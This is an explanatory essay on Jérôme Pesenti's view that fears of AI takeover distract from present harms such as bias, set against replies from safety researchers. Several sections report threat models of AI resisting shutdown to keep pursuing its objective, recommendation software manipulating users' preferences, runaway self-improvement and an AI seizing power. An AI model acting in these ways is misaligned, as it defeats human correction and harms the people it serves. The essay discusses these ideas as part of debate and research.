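# Jérôme Pesenti's view that talk of AI takeover distracts from present harms

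## What Pesenti said about AI risk, and where

Jérôme Pesenti is a French scientist and entrepreneur who ran artificial intelligence at Facebook, later Meta, from 2018 to 2022. In May 2020 he argued that Elon Musk's warnings about machines taking over drew attention to the wrong dangers and away from problems such as unfairness in AI systems already in use. He made the argument in a few tweets, expanded on it in one recorded talk shortly afterwards, and returned to parts of it in later interviews.

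Pesenti studied philosophy and cognitive science before taking a doctorate in mathematics, according to ActuIA's *Jérôme Pesenti*, a French career profile. In 2000 he co-founded Vivisimo, a search-engine company. IBM bought it in 2012, and he then led the development of Watson, IBM's AI platform. He left in 2016 for BenevolentAI, which applies AI to drug discovery, and was its chief executive until Facebook hired him in January 2018, as Research Live's *Facebook hires head of AI research* reported. The post, vice president of AI, was new. Some reports said he was replacing Yann LeCun, who had founded FAIR, Facebook's fundamental AI research laboratory. Pesenti corrected this in Gayet's *Un interview de Jérôme Pesenti*, saying that LeCun directed the science while he himself managed the team, then 500 people. Meta (2022) announced on 2 June 2022 that he would leave in the middle of that month,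 as the company moved most of his central AI organisation into its product groups under a plan of his own. He then founded Sizzle AI, which makes an AI tutor.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI able to do the full range of intellectual tasks that people can; Pesenti rejects the term. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Present harms are those caused by AI systems already in use, such as biased decisions or unsafe behaviour. The distraction claim is that talk of AI takeover draws attention or effort away from present harms. Many people besides Pesenti have made this claim. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio disputes it in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*.

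### The tweets of May 2020

Pesenti disliked the term AGI before he quarrelled with Musk. "I don't believe in AGI," he told Kahn (2020) in *Facebook wants better A.I. tools. But superintelligent systems?*, published in *Fortune* that January. He argued that the term describes nothing, because human intelligence is not a single general-purpose system, and that people had confused it with the Singularity, the supposed moment when machine intelligence passes human intelligence and everything changes. He preferred to talk about learning goals, such as software that carries a skill from one task to another or learns from less data. Most people would call those steps towards more general AI, so he seems to have been objecting to the concept more than to a line of research.

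The exchange with Musk began with a CNBC report on 12 May 2020, in which unnamed AI researchers and executives questioned Musk's understanding of their field. Musk had co-founded OpenAI and had warned for years that AI would soon outsmart people and could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Pesenti responded on Twitter the next morning, according to Business Insider's *Facebook's head of AI says Elon Musk 'has no idea'* (2020). He wrote that many people in AI would be happy to criticise Musk in public. He also wrote that Musk did not know what he was talking about, that there was no such thing as AGI, and that "we are nowhere near matching human intelligence".

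In a follow-up tweet the same day, which The Next Web reproduced, Pesenti made three numbered points. The first was that AGI is a meaningless concept that people should not even talk about. The second was only a quoted phrase, "gonna be upon us very quickly", with a link; Pesenti seems to have meant it as an example of Musk's predictions. The third was that AI carries many risks, but Musk talks about "the wrong ones (machines taking over)" and so distracts people from "the real issues (eg fairness)".

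Fairness is the only real issue Pesenti names in the tweet, and he marks it as an example with "eg". He doesn't explain why takeover is a wrong risk to talk about. The reader has to infer the reason from his two preceding points, that the idea behind the fear has no content and that the date attached to it is far too early.

Smith (2020), in *Elon Musk tweets 'Facebook sucks' at company's Head of AI after criticism*, quotes an anonymous executive who had already told CNBC that much of the AI community saw Musk as "a negative distraction". The executive's complaint was that Musk's loose remarks gave the public an unrealistic idea of how mature AI was. Pesenti shared that worry, but he was also concerned about which harms people attend to.

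Rogers reported for Fox News that Musk's whole reply, on Thursday 14 May, was "Facebook sucks". Pesenti described his remarks as personal opinion. The argument would have ended there if Pesenti had not had a speaking engagement coming up.

### The talk with Matt Turck

Pesenti spoke at Data Driven NYC, a New York event series on data and AI, which was holding its first online session because of the pandemic. The host published the video and transcript on 10 June 2020 as *Facebook as an AI company* (Turck, 2020), which gives no date for the event. At the start, Turck mentions the "public Twitter beef" with Musk, so the conversation took place between mid-May and 10 June. Most of it concerns Facebook's products and software. Near the end, Turck asked what was realistic about AGI and what was not, and Pesenti gave his fullest known account of his view.

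Pesenti began by saying that nobody was near human-level intelligence, and his evidence was his own team's BlenderBot, a chatbot that Facebook had just released as open source. It had 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training). He was proud of it and said that a person could talk to it for half an hour without getting bored, but would soon notice how little common sense it had. He thought that nobody had a good idea of when machines would match people. The transcript is garbled here. In the printed version, he says that it will happen in the next two or three decades and then immediately says that it will take much longer, so a "not" has probably dropped out. It is safe to say that he ruled out the next decade and expected the wait to be much longer. He added that suggesting human-level AI was around the corner would do everybody a disservice.

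He then said he was on "a bit of a crusade" against the term "general intelligence". He argues that human intelligence is not general, because it evolved for survival on this planet and is full of biases that suit that purpose. Since our only example of high intelligence is specialised, he reasons, the term refers to nothing, and a machine that matched people would not have general intelligence either.

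This argument is weaker than it sounds, because Pesenti also conceded that people have a more general intelligence than computers do. Generality then comes in degrees, and AGI can mean intelligence as general as a human's, which is roughly how most people define it. The specialised origins of the human mind don't show that a machine could not do what people do. His other complaint about the word is harder to answer. He said people sometimes use it to mean human-level AI and sometimes to mean something that will solve every problem, and they slide from one to the other. Press coverage from 2020 supports this. Smith described AGI as a machine that can learn anything a human being could, while Kahn described it as human-like "or even superhuman" intelligence. Those are different thresholds, so a forecast or warning about one can't be assumed to apply to the other.

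Pesenti objected to the word "general" but accepted the word "intelligence". When a questioner cited the Berkeley researcher Michael Jordan, who holds that today's systems do not deserve the name AI, Pesenti disagreed. He was willing to call image recognition and Go-playing programs intelligent, though only a "sliver" of intelligence as a whole.

The slide between meanings matters to Pesenti because it lets people assume that reaching human level would mean reaching a singularity, or a system that keeps improving itself. He denied this but gave no reason, perhaps because he felt that none was needed to deny that one thing follows from the other. His denial means only that runaway improvement *need not* follow from human-level AI. He did not make the much larger claim that it *will not* follow, which is what it would take to make takeover something nobody has to think about.

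Pesenti said that AI "has some really, really critical issues" today, and that nobody needs to imagine a singularity to face them. He named three kinds of work, but did not distinguish the third from a fourth idea, control.

Systems should be less biased and should be fair, which means working equally well for different groups of people, whatever their skin colour, race or origin, and not discriminating against them. An unsigned company article, Facebook (2021), later used almost the same definition and acknowledged that no number or checklist could capture fairness. Pesenti had said something similar when an audience member asked how a chatbot trained on the web forum Reddit could avoid Reddit's prejudices. He replied that he would not train a production chatbot on Reddit. But he also thought that intelligence is biased by nature, because it means drawing quick conclusions from too little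 information. The task is to decide which biases are unacceptable, then monitor systems for them and train against them.

Systems should also be robust, meaning they behave reliably in conditions that differ from those they were trained on. Pesenti's example was a self-driving car that must not suddenly run off the side of the road. Facebook's idea of robustness also covers behaviour under deliberate attack, which he did not mention.

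Pesenti also said that AI systems should be transparent, in a way that gives people enough control over them. Later in the session he explained why he preferred "transparent" to "explainable". People use programs every day without reading the code, he said, and trust other people whom they cannot explain. But users need to know what a system optimises for, what data it uses and what its limits are. He admitted that researchers did not yet understand well what would give people grounds for trust.

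Pesenti said that one can project thirty years ahead to the problem of computers taking over the world, but that nobody has to picture it to start work now. He said that projecting to a far-off future was making people forget the real problems of today: whether the AI in a car is robust before the car goes on the road, and whether the AI that moderates posts treats everybody fairly. He said people should debate these problems, and that work on them would "lead to actually protecting us against potential side effects in the far future".

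Turck moved on to a question about start-ups, so nobody asked Pesenti to defend that last step, which changes his position a good deal. In the tweet he treated takeover simply as the wrong risk, whereas in the talk he treated it as a distant one that people should prepare for by fixing the systems that exist. On this view, someone who worries about takeover loses little by following his advice, but that depends on how much of the present work would carry over to much stronger systems. It is easy to see how research on control or robustness might still be useful, and harder to see how removing racial bias from a moderation tool would be. Pesenti did not discuss this. He also gave no evidence that talk of takeover is a distraction, such as research that had lost funding or regulators who had neglected present harms. He presented the claim as an observation about a debate that "bugs" him.

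Pesenti did not list deepfakes (synthetic video or audio of real people) or misleading posts among the real problems that he said takeover talk distracted from, though many people would count them as present harms. He had discussed them at some length earlier in the session, but as a moderation problem for Facebook. He saw this as a continuing arms race that the company could fight by detecting and labelling such content but would never finally win, and he compared it to the misleading claims that people have spread since the printing press.

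### GPT-3 and the 2022 podcast

A few weeks later, on 18 July 2020, Pesenti gave a specific example by posting tweets written by GPT-3, then the most capable language model. OpenAI had begun to give outside developers access to it, and one of them had built an app that wrote tweets from a single word. Pesenti tried "Jews", "black", "women" and "holocaust". In his tweet, which AIhub reprinted, he called GPT-3 surprising and creative but also "unsafe due to harmful biases", and said the field needed more progress on responsible AI before anyone put such models into products. Synced reported in *As Its GPT-3 Model Wows the World* (2020) that he also suggested OpenAI had opened access too early.

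Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly and conceded the concern. He wrote that bias was a large part of why OpenAI had started with a limited beta, and that it would review apps for safety before they went live. He added that OpenAI did not yet run a service for billions of people, presumably a reference to Facebook. OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 supported Pesenti's criticism, since it had reported the bias. According to Axios' *The continuing problem of AI bias* (2020), OpenAI's researchers found that the model described women by their appearance more often than it did men and associated Black people with consistently low sentiment. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 222* now lists the app's output as a case of discrimination and toxicity, with Pesenti's tweet as the only report.

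As the episode shows, Pesenti considered an AI system unsafe if it insulted people because of their race or religion, whether or not it was intelligent or had aims of its own.

Pesenti discussed the subject again after he had left Meta, on *Gradient Dissent*, the podcast of the machine-learning software company Weights & Biases, which published the episode in December 2022. The host, Lukas Biewald, asked about large language models, and Pesenti's full answer is in Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti*. He said the models were advancing fast but had two kinds of problem, control and bias. On control, he said that users often don't get what they ask for, that rewording the prompt is an unreliable remedy, and that nobody can guarantee the result. On bias, he said that anyone who typed "CEO", "assistant" or "fast food worker" into one of the new image generators would see a stereotype practically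 every time. He thought it would be terrible to put such a system into production.

"Control" here means that a system gives users the output they want. Pesenti was not talking about whether humans can correct or stop a system that acts against them, which is what people who worry about takeover mean by the word.

Biewald then asked Pesenti where he stood on the limits of these models, and he placed himself "squarely in the middle". He was talking about their capability, not their danger. He put Gary Marcus, a New York University professor known for criticising deep learning, at one end and the enthusiasts who talk about AGI at the other. Pesenti thought Marcus overdid it, because the progress was undeniable and Pesenti himself would not have predicted it a year earlier. But he also thought that nobody was anywhere close to human intelligence, estimating that the field had come one per cent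 of the way. He still considered AGI a "bullshit term" because, in his view, intelligence is by definition never general.

He came close to undercutting that last point later in the same conversation. While discussing drug discovery, he marvelled that a single model design, the transformer, could learn the patterns of text, images and even proteins, which no human brain can read. It seemed to him "generic even more than human intelligence". He did not connect this remark with his objection to AGI, but it is hard to hold both that intelligence is never general and that one kind of computation is more generic than the human kind.

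### Later interviews, and views that are not his

Since founding Sizzle he has talked mostly about education, as in the Silicon Republic interview *Former Meta VP says AI has ‘thrown a wrench’ in education* (2024), but he has continued to discuss AI risk. EdPost's *AI and Education*, a conversation from these years, covered concerns about AI becoming too advanced. He was also the guest on *Why AI-powered human-like robots running amok won’t happen*, an episode of Yahoo Finance's business programme Opening Bid. That title is the programme's wording and is not evidence of how he would put the point.

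In the 2020 tweets and the Turck talk, Pesenti speaks of machines or computers "taking over" but does not mention human extinction. It therefore goes too far to say that he dismissed existential risk as such, although takeover is the form of it that people most often fear from AI. News reports on the Musk exchange printed Pesenti's tweets next to rougher remarks about Musk that came from colleagues at Facebook, not from Pesenti.

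When Pesenti said AI was going to "hit a wall," he meant that growth in computing power would have to slow, not that progress would stop. He told Turck that the computing resources behind the top models had been growing about tenfold a year and that no company could pay for that indefinitely. In the same answer, he said that larger models were still bringing gains, which had surprised him, and that he was pushing his own team to build bigger ones.

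## How his view fitted Facebook's and Meta's position

Pesenti called his tweets about Musk a "personal opinion" and added that colleagues at Facebook agreed with him, naming LeCun and the research scientist Edward Grefenstette. Facebook declined to comment, according to Smith, and so never adopted the tweets as its position. LeCun's own reply on Twitter, as Smith reports it, was only that Tesla's engineers still needed PyTorch, a free machine-learning library developed mostly at Facebook. That leaves Pesenti's word as Smith's only evidence that colleagues agreed.

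Pesenti's opinion was an easy one to hold at Facebook. Mark Zuckerberg, the company's founder and chief executive, had quarrelled with Elon Musk over the same subject in July 2017, six months before Pesenti arrived. Musk had just called AI the greatest risk facing civilisation and asked for swift regulation. When a viewer asked about this during a live broadcast from Zuckerberg's back garden, Zuckerberg replied that he was optimistic, and that people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" were being "pretty irresponsible". Lui (2017), in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, adds that Zuckerberg listed ways in which AI would improve lives and conceded that people must be careful about what they build.

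Zuckerberg and Pesenti both thought Musk's warnings did damage, but Zuckerberg contrasted them with the benefits of AI and Pesenti with its other risks. Zuckerberg's reported answer contains nothing like Pesenti's claim that talk of AI takeover distracts from present harms.

LeCun has argued about takeover at much greater length than Pesenti. At a Meta event in Paris in June 2023, he called it "preposterous" to think that people would stumble into building a superintelligence that escaped before anyone noticed. According to Kahn (2023), in *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers 'preposterous'*, he reasoned that people would not be stupid enough to release such a system without testing it in closed environments. LeCun compared discussing AI safety now to discussing the safety of turbojets in 1930, before anyone had invented them. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he said that intelligence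 does not bring a desire to dominate, a desire he attributed to the evolution of social, hierarchical species. He also thought that engineers could hard-wire objectives into a system so that it could not produce an output that broke them.

TIME's editors added a note saying that the trial and error behind safe air travel had killed thousands of passengers. This seriously weakens LeCun's comparison, because people who fear an AI takeover think there might be no chance to try again.

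Pesenti made none of these arguments, and one of them is hard to reconcile with his own. He thought that fixing today's systems would help protect people in the far future. LeCun expected the field to abandon large language models within a few years, and thought it was too early to discuss the safety of whatever replaced them. If LeCun was right, less of the work on today's systems would apply to later ones than Pesenti hoped.

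Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, came closer to Pesenti's point about timing. He told the BBC in July 2023 that many existential warnings "relate to models that don't currently exist", and that the current ones were in many ways "quite stupid". Meta had just announced that it would give away its language model Llama 2, so Clegg had a release to defend (Taylor, 2023, *Meta top exec Nick Clegg says A.I. large language models are actually*). He went further than Pesenti by denying that the models had any autonomous intelligence, whereas Pesenti had been willing to call weaker systems intelligent. Pesenti had left the company a year before LeCun and Clegg made these remarks.

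### What Facebook did about present harms

Facebook had strong commercial reasons to work on some of the harms that Pesenti named. In IEEE Spectrum's *Facebook’s CTO Is at War With Bad Content*, Mike Schroepfer, the company's chief technology officer and Pesenti's boss, called content moderation "probably existential" for Facebook. Pesenti told Turck that 30,000 moderators could not keep up with billions of items a day, so software did most of the flagging. His researchers developed language models that could moderate posts even in languages with little digital text to learn from. Kahn had given Burmese as an example in 2020, an important one because hate speech on Facebook had helped fuel the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar.

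The company also ran public competitions. More than 2,000 people entered its Deepfake Detection Challenge, according to Facebook. For the Hateful Memes Challenge, it released over 10,000 examples that combined pictures and text. A harmless picture and a harmless caption can be insulting together, so software has to interpret both at once. Pesenti said that Facebook created much of the data from scratch because it could not assume that users had agreed to share their posts with researchers.

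After leaving Meta, he told Weights & Biases that AI took the first action in more than 95 per cent of cases for problems such as hate speech and bullying, and that the amount of hate speech had fallen threefold since Meta introduced AI.

The first figure is easy to mistake for a share of all hate speech. When Zuckerberg gave Congress a similar one in March 2021, he meant the share of *removed* hate speech that software had dealt with, as his words in AEI's *The Use of AI in Online Content Moderation* make clear. If people post 1,000 hateful messages and Facebook removes 40, of which software caught 38, the figure is 95 per cent even though 960 messages are still up. LeCun was probably using the same measure when he told TIME that automatic detection had risen from about 25 per cent to 95 per cent in five years.

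Prevalence, the share of views that go to hateful content, is more informative. Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, put it at 5 views in every 10,000 when he answered critical press reports in 2021, and said it had fallen by almost half over three quarters. ITPro reported his response in *Facebook claims AI managed to reduce hate speech by 50%*. But prevalence is still an average, and it depends on the company's own definition of hate speech. Pesenti acknowledged that the statistics did not show what people experienced, which varied greatly with their language, culture and country. He said this experience mattered more than whether the company had enforced its policies.

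Facebook's record on fairness was mixed too. In 2019, VentureBeat reported from a conference where Pesenti spoke that the camera in Facebook's Portal video-calling device had failed to work on people with darker skin. Lade Obamehinti, a manager at the company, discovered this when the camera failed on her, and she started an internal programme to check products for bias. Pesenti told the conference that bias usually came from data sets rather than the people who built the systems, but he also wanted a more diverse field. He said progress was "still very far from where we ought to be".

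By June 2021, Facebook had organised its responsible AI work under five headings: privacy and security, fairness and inclusion, robustness and safety, transparency and control, and accountability and governance. The middle three were the concerns Pesenti had raised in the Turck talk. The company described tools that measured bias in its models, a team that attacked its moderation systems to find weaknesses, and explanations of why users saw particular posts, but it did not mention AGI or takeover.

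In the 2022 reorganisation that accompanied Pesenti's departure, Meta placed its Responsible AI team under Social Impact, a group that made tools for non-profits (*Meta Decentralizes AI Effort*). That September it disbanded a separate Responsible Innovation team of about two dozen engineers and ethics specialists. It planned to reassign most of them but did not guarantee everyone a job, according to Fortune (2022). Meta (2023) was still reporting progress on fairness and transparency in January 2023, but in November it split up the Responsible AI team too. Most members moved to generative AI, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023).

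Meta gave up a central team that could press for fairness when a product group would rather not. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University told TechTarget that the staff might continue their work in other parts of Meta, and there is some logic in putting ethics specialists closer to engineers. Meta also said the staff would go on supporting responsible development.

Pesenti also favoured openness. He told Turck that Facebook did not sell AI and therefore gained when outsiders improved its models, and that publishing them let people check exaggerated claims. This policy is easier to defend if takeover is not a serious risk, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. For example, Meta tried to restrict its first LLaMA model to selected researchers in 2023, but the model leaked online. LeCun acknowledged to TIME that people who believe the risks are existential have no trade-off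 to make between openness and safety.

### The charge of self-interest

In the spring of 2020, around the time of Pesenti's tweets, Facebook's AI communications director offered the journalist Karen Hao a closer look at the company's AI work. Hao chose to write about the Responsible AI team and wanted to ask about misinformation and hate speech, but the company's representatives would discuss only bias.

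Hao (2021), in *How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation*, traces this to September 2018. President Trump had accused Facebook and other platforms of bias against conservatives, and three weeks later Zuckerberg met the team's head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, and made AI bias his top priority. Hao argues that this work suited the company because it could help avoid regulation without slowing growth. Reducing misinformation and extremism would have meant changing the recommendation systems that kept people on the site. According to an internal presentation in 2016, those systems accounted for 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups. A later task force proposed ways to reduce polarisation but conceded that some were "antigrowth", and most were not taken forward.

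Pesenti's list of real problems has the same gap. He asked that moderation be fair, but did not mention the damage recommendations can do by promoting divisive posts. He told Turck that ranking was one of the products his team worked on. He later told Weights & Biases that recommendation and advertising had justified his team's whole budget several times over, though he found it "kind of disappointing" that advertising was AI's most successful use. One of Hao's interviewees, Ellery Roberts Biddle, complained that "responsible AI" meant whatever a company decided to care about.

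Facebook replied that it had built the team because it was the right thing to do, and that many other teams also worked on misinformation. A better defence of Pesenti is that fairness was an uncomfortable subject for Facebook, since the US housing department had accused it of using race to decide who saw housing advertisements. Pesenti also wanted people to know what a system optimises for, and a company that took this seriously would have to be frank about the pursuit of engagement that Hao describes.

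Self-interest doesn't show that a claim is false, and Meta's opponents had interests too. LeCun suspected companies that favoured licensing powerful models of wanting to shut out open-source competitors. He also admitted that working at Meta coloured his opinion "to some extent". Hao's evidence is a good reason to check Pesenti's list for omissions, but it doesn't show whether takeover belongs on it.

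### From rejecting AGI to building superintelligence

Pesenti's dislike of the term AGI was never quite company policy. Kahn pointed out in 2020 that LeCun had set up FAIR with the explicit goal of creating human-like intelligence. Pesenti himself measured progress by how far the field had come towards that goal, but he objected to calling it "general". In January 2024 Zuckerberg announced that Meta's long-term aim was to build general intelligence. In May 2025 Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* reported that a new unit called AGI Foundations would be responsible for the Llama models.

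Meta changed course again a month later. It paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, and Zuckerberg put its former head, Alexandr Wang, at the centre of Meta's AI work. Wang is now chief AI officer and leads Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to *‘Superintelligence is arriving’* (Lichtenberg, 2026). LeCun left at the end of 2025 to found his own company. Zuckerberg promised "personal superintelligence for everyone" in a 2025 letter quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg wants to give everyone their own personal superintelligence*.

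In August 2026 Zuckerberg wrote in *The Future is for Everyone* that people would be able to use superintelligence within the next few years. He found it "surprising" that so many AI developers talked of doom, much as he had in 2017. He had answered them then by pointing only to the benefits, but he now also argued that a few institutions might control the technology, and proposed a "balance of power" as the foundation of safety. Like Pesenti, he thought others were worrying about the wrong danger, but his concern was concentrated power rather than unfairness.

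The charge of self-interest also applies to Zuckerberg's essay, because a company that plans to distribute superintelligence to billions of people gains if centralisation is the main danger. PPC Land counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's computing. *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) noted that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company. According to *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026), Zuckerberg still argued for wide access to models, though Meta had moved away from its earlier Llama strategy.

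Wang has departed much further from Pesenti's position. On 22 November 2026, after a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with its model Claude, Wang wrote on X that superintelligence was arriving and that models would clearly be able to automate all AI research. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a system a thousand times more capable than humans in every field. He treated a self-improving system as a danger that people had to act on within the next year. Pesenti had told Turck in 2020 that reaching human-level intelligence need not lead to such a system.

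Wang did not conclude that loss of control was certain. He criticised colleagues in the industry for assuming that superintelligence was inevitable, and wrote that nobody should accept a "handover" of society to AI. Mills (2026) places this in a dispute over whether people should willingly give decisions to superintelligent systems, as some Anthropic employees favour (*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*). Wang's post covered both this worry and the separate one about machines seizing power.

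Like Pesenti's tweets, the post appeared on a personal account, but Wang defended it by pointing to what Meta had done. He said the company was investing more in safety every day, and that Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories, including Meta's, to use most of their computing power to serve customers and not for self-improving AI. Giella (2026) quotes this defence in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*, and Lichtenberg adds that Wang cited a delay of several months to Meta's Muse model. Meta has therefore dropped Pesenti's objection to AGI and his long timescale, and its AI chief now warns publicly about the risk that Pesenti called the wrong one, though Zuckerberg is still impatient with talk of doom.

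Like Pesenti, the company still has faith in AI moderation, though it has changed how it uses the software. In January 2025 Zuckerberg said that automatic filters would focus on illegal and severe violations, while Meta would wait for users to report lesser ones, in an announcement quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models then took over about half of the moderation requests that people had handled, and that Meta plans to raise the share above 90 per cent for some kinds of content.

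In *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta promises that people will still handle high-risk decisions. Aswad, Carozza and colleagues co-chair the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. In *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, they see large potential benefits, such as fewer wrongful removals, but also risks. Employees have warned that the move to AI moderation is too fast. Meta answers that in its tests the models make 13 per cent fewer errors than people and catch 10 per cent more violations. Those are company-wide averages, so Pesenti's caveat about language and country applies to them too.

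## How safety researchers and ethics critics see the same choice

Pesenti's tweets imply two reasons for calling takeover the wrong risk: AGI is an empty idea, and human-level AI is far off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, had answered both kinds of argument seven months earlier. In his article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (IEEE Spectrum, October 2019), he replies to Zuckerberg and LeCun by name.

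### Russell's case

Engineers usually give an AI system an objective and let it find the actions that best achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model and thinks it is a mistake, because nobody can write down everything that people care about. His *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) describes what happens to the things left out. If a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, because even a slight gain in the objective outweighs any loss in the variables it omits.

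A more capable system finds more of these trades, so it is more dangerous. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell writes that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who cannot state their preferences completely and correctly. The machine does not have to be malicious or conscious.

Russell rejects the usual reply that people could switch the machine off. He thinks a superintelligent system would foresee this and prevent it, since it can't achieve its objective once it is off. LeCun had said that AI would have no instinct for self-preservation unless someone built one in. Russell answers similarly that staying on would help a system achieve almost any objective. His argument applies only to a system that understands its situation well enough to act on it, so he ties it to machines far more capable than those of 2019.

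His remedy is to make machines uncertain about what people want. Such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their decision to do so is evidence about their preferences. Nothing on Pesenti's list of fairness, robustness and transparency would give a machine that reason.

Russell also answers an argument close to Pesenti's complaint about the word "general". The technology writer Kevin Kelly had argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning people are not smarter than chimpanzees. Yet chimpanzees survive only because people allow it. Russell accepts much of Kelly's premise, and wrote in 2022 that no single scale fits AI and that there would be no one moment when it "exceeds human intelligence". His reply also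 works against Pesenti's complaint, because a machine could take power by being better at the things that bring power, whether or not anyone calls it general.

Russell and Pesenti held fairly similar views on timing. Russell denied in 2022 that general-purpose AI was close and thought it needed several conceptual breakthroughs. But he argues that if astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit Earth in 2069, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work. When to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as when the problem arrives, and nobody knows how long a solution for AI will take.

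### A feed ranked for clicks

Russell's favourite present-day example is the social media feed. Suppose a network ranks posts by the chance that a user will click on them, and that users click on 4 in 100 calm posts and 5 in 100 angry ones (the numbers are invented). Because the objective counts only clicks, the software will put the angry post first every time, for one extra click per hundred posts, even if this leaves readers misinformed or hostile to their neighbours. Russell's *k* variables include clicks but not the state of public debate.

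Now suppose the software learns over months, and that repeatedly showing users angry posts raises their click rate on such posts from 5 in 100 to 8 in 100. The software can then get more clicks by changing users' tastes than by serving the tastes they already have, even though nobody has told it to manipulate anyone.

Russell thinks this has happened. In 2019 he wrote that such algorithms had had "disastrous consequences for democratic systems". In the later *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he writes more cautiously that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism, which is the safer wording. Hao reported on an internal Facebook presentation about how many people joined extremist groups through recommendations. The presentation is evidence that these systems promoted harmful material, but not that they had learned to reshape their users.

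Facebook's feed does harm now through the same fault that Russell fears in a superintelligent machine, but the obstacles to correcting it are different. Facebook's engineers could have changed the feed's objective, and the obstacle was that some of the proposed changes were "antigrowth". A much more capable system might itself resist the change. Bengio argues that a dangerous AI could be hard to unplug for both kinds of reason, because of its own drive to keep running and because of the incentives of people who depend on it.

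Pesenti wanted people to know what a system optimises for, which would help them notice a fault like this but not decide what the system should optimise for instead.

### Why Bengio changed his mind

Yoshua Bengio once held a view rather like Pesenti's while working on present harms. He helped bring about the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI and led an international working group on the subject from 2020 to 2022. He had read Russell's *Human Compatible* before it came out and understood its argument. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, as he recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, and the systems in his laboratory were too incompetent to feel like a threat.

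When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Yoshua Bengio first looked for its failures, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more than the failures he had found. GPT-4 was then visibly better at deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. The improvement probably required no new principle, only more computing power and training. He had spent over two years on his own method for closing that gap, so he could easily imagine someone closing it. By August 2023 he was 90 per cent confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He had also signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he said that he probably would not have signed it a year earlier.

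Bengio also changed his mind about what would follow human-level AI. Pesenti had denied, without giving a reason, that it would lead to a singularity. Bengio thinks it might, partly because computers can share what they have learned many orders of magnitude faster than people can through speech, which carries about 39 bits per second. He also argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024) that a company that trained one model as good as the best AI researchers could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. This does not prove that runaway progress would follow, since the copies would compete for the same computers to run their experiments, but it does make Pesenti's unexplained denial look weak.

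People have asked Bengio to stop talking about catastrophe because it would "suck all the air out of the room". He says he would see their point if they had a strong argument that catastrophe was impossible, but without such an argument he compares the request to ignoring future sea-level rise because climate change is already causing droughts. He treats discrimination as an existing case of misalignment, a gap between what people intend and what a system does, and expects such gaps to do more damage as systems gain power. Audits, testing and public oversight would help with both discrimination and catastrophic risk.

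In 2023 he went further and claimed that attention to existential risk was doing more for the regulation of current harms than any earlier effort. He formed this impression within months of ChatGPT's release, when governments were making encouraging statements. Fortune (2026) reports that he has since grown more optimistic about finding a technical fix, having felt "desperate" three years before.

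### Hendrycks and the extinction statement

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit directed by Dan Hendrycks, released a one-sentence statement calling for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Russell and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not.

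Hendrycks argued that it would be "reckless to exclusively prioritize present harms" and also reckless to ignore them, according to Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same*. In the press release, he named misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks and noted that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19. The sentence that people signed mentions no present harm from AI, so anyone who read only that sentence would not have known he took both kinds of risk seriously. A government that could pass only one bill also couldn't use his principle to decide which problem to address.

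### Where Pesenti and the safety researchers overlap

Seven years before the statement, one of its signatories, Dario Amodei, wrote about AI safety in a way that Pesenti might have liked. Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was then at Google Brain. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wrote that people can discuss accidents usefully without extreme scenarios about superintelligence, which can lead to imprecise speculation. They preferred the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase to take the quickest route, or put a wet mop in an electrical socket while experimenting. It might also use habits learned in the office on a factory floor, where they would be dangerous. That last failure is poor robustness, the fault Pesenti feared in a self-driving car. Amodei and colleagues supported work on fairness but left it to others.

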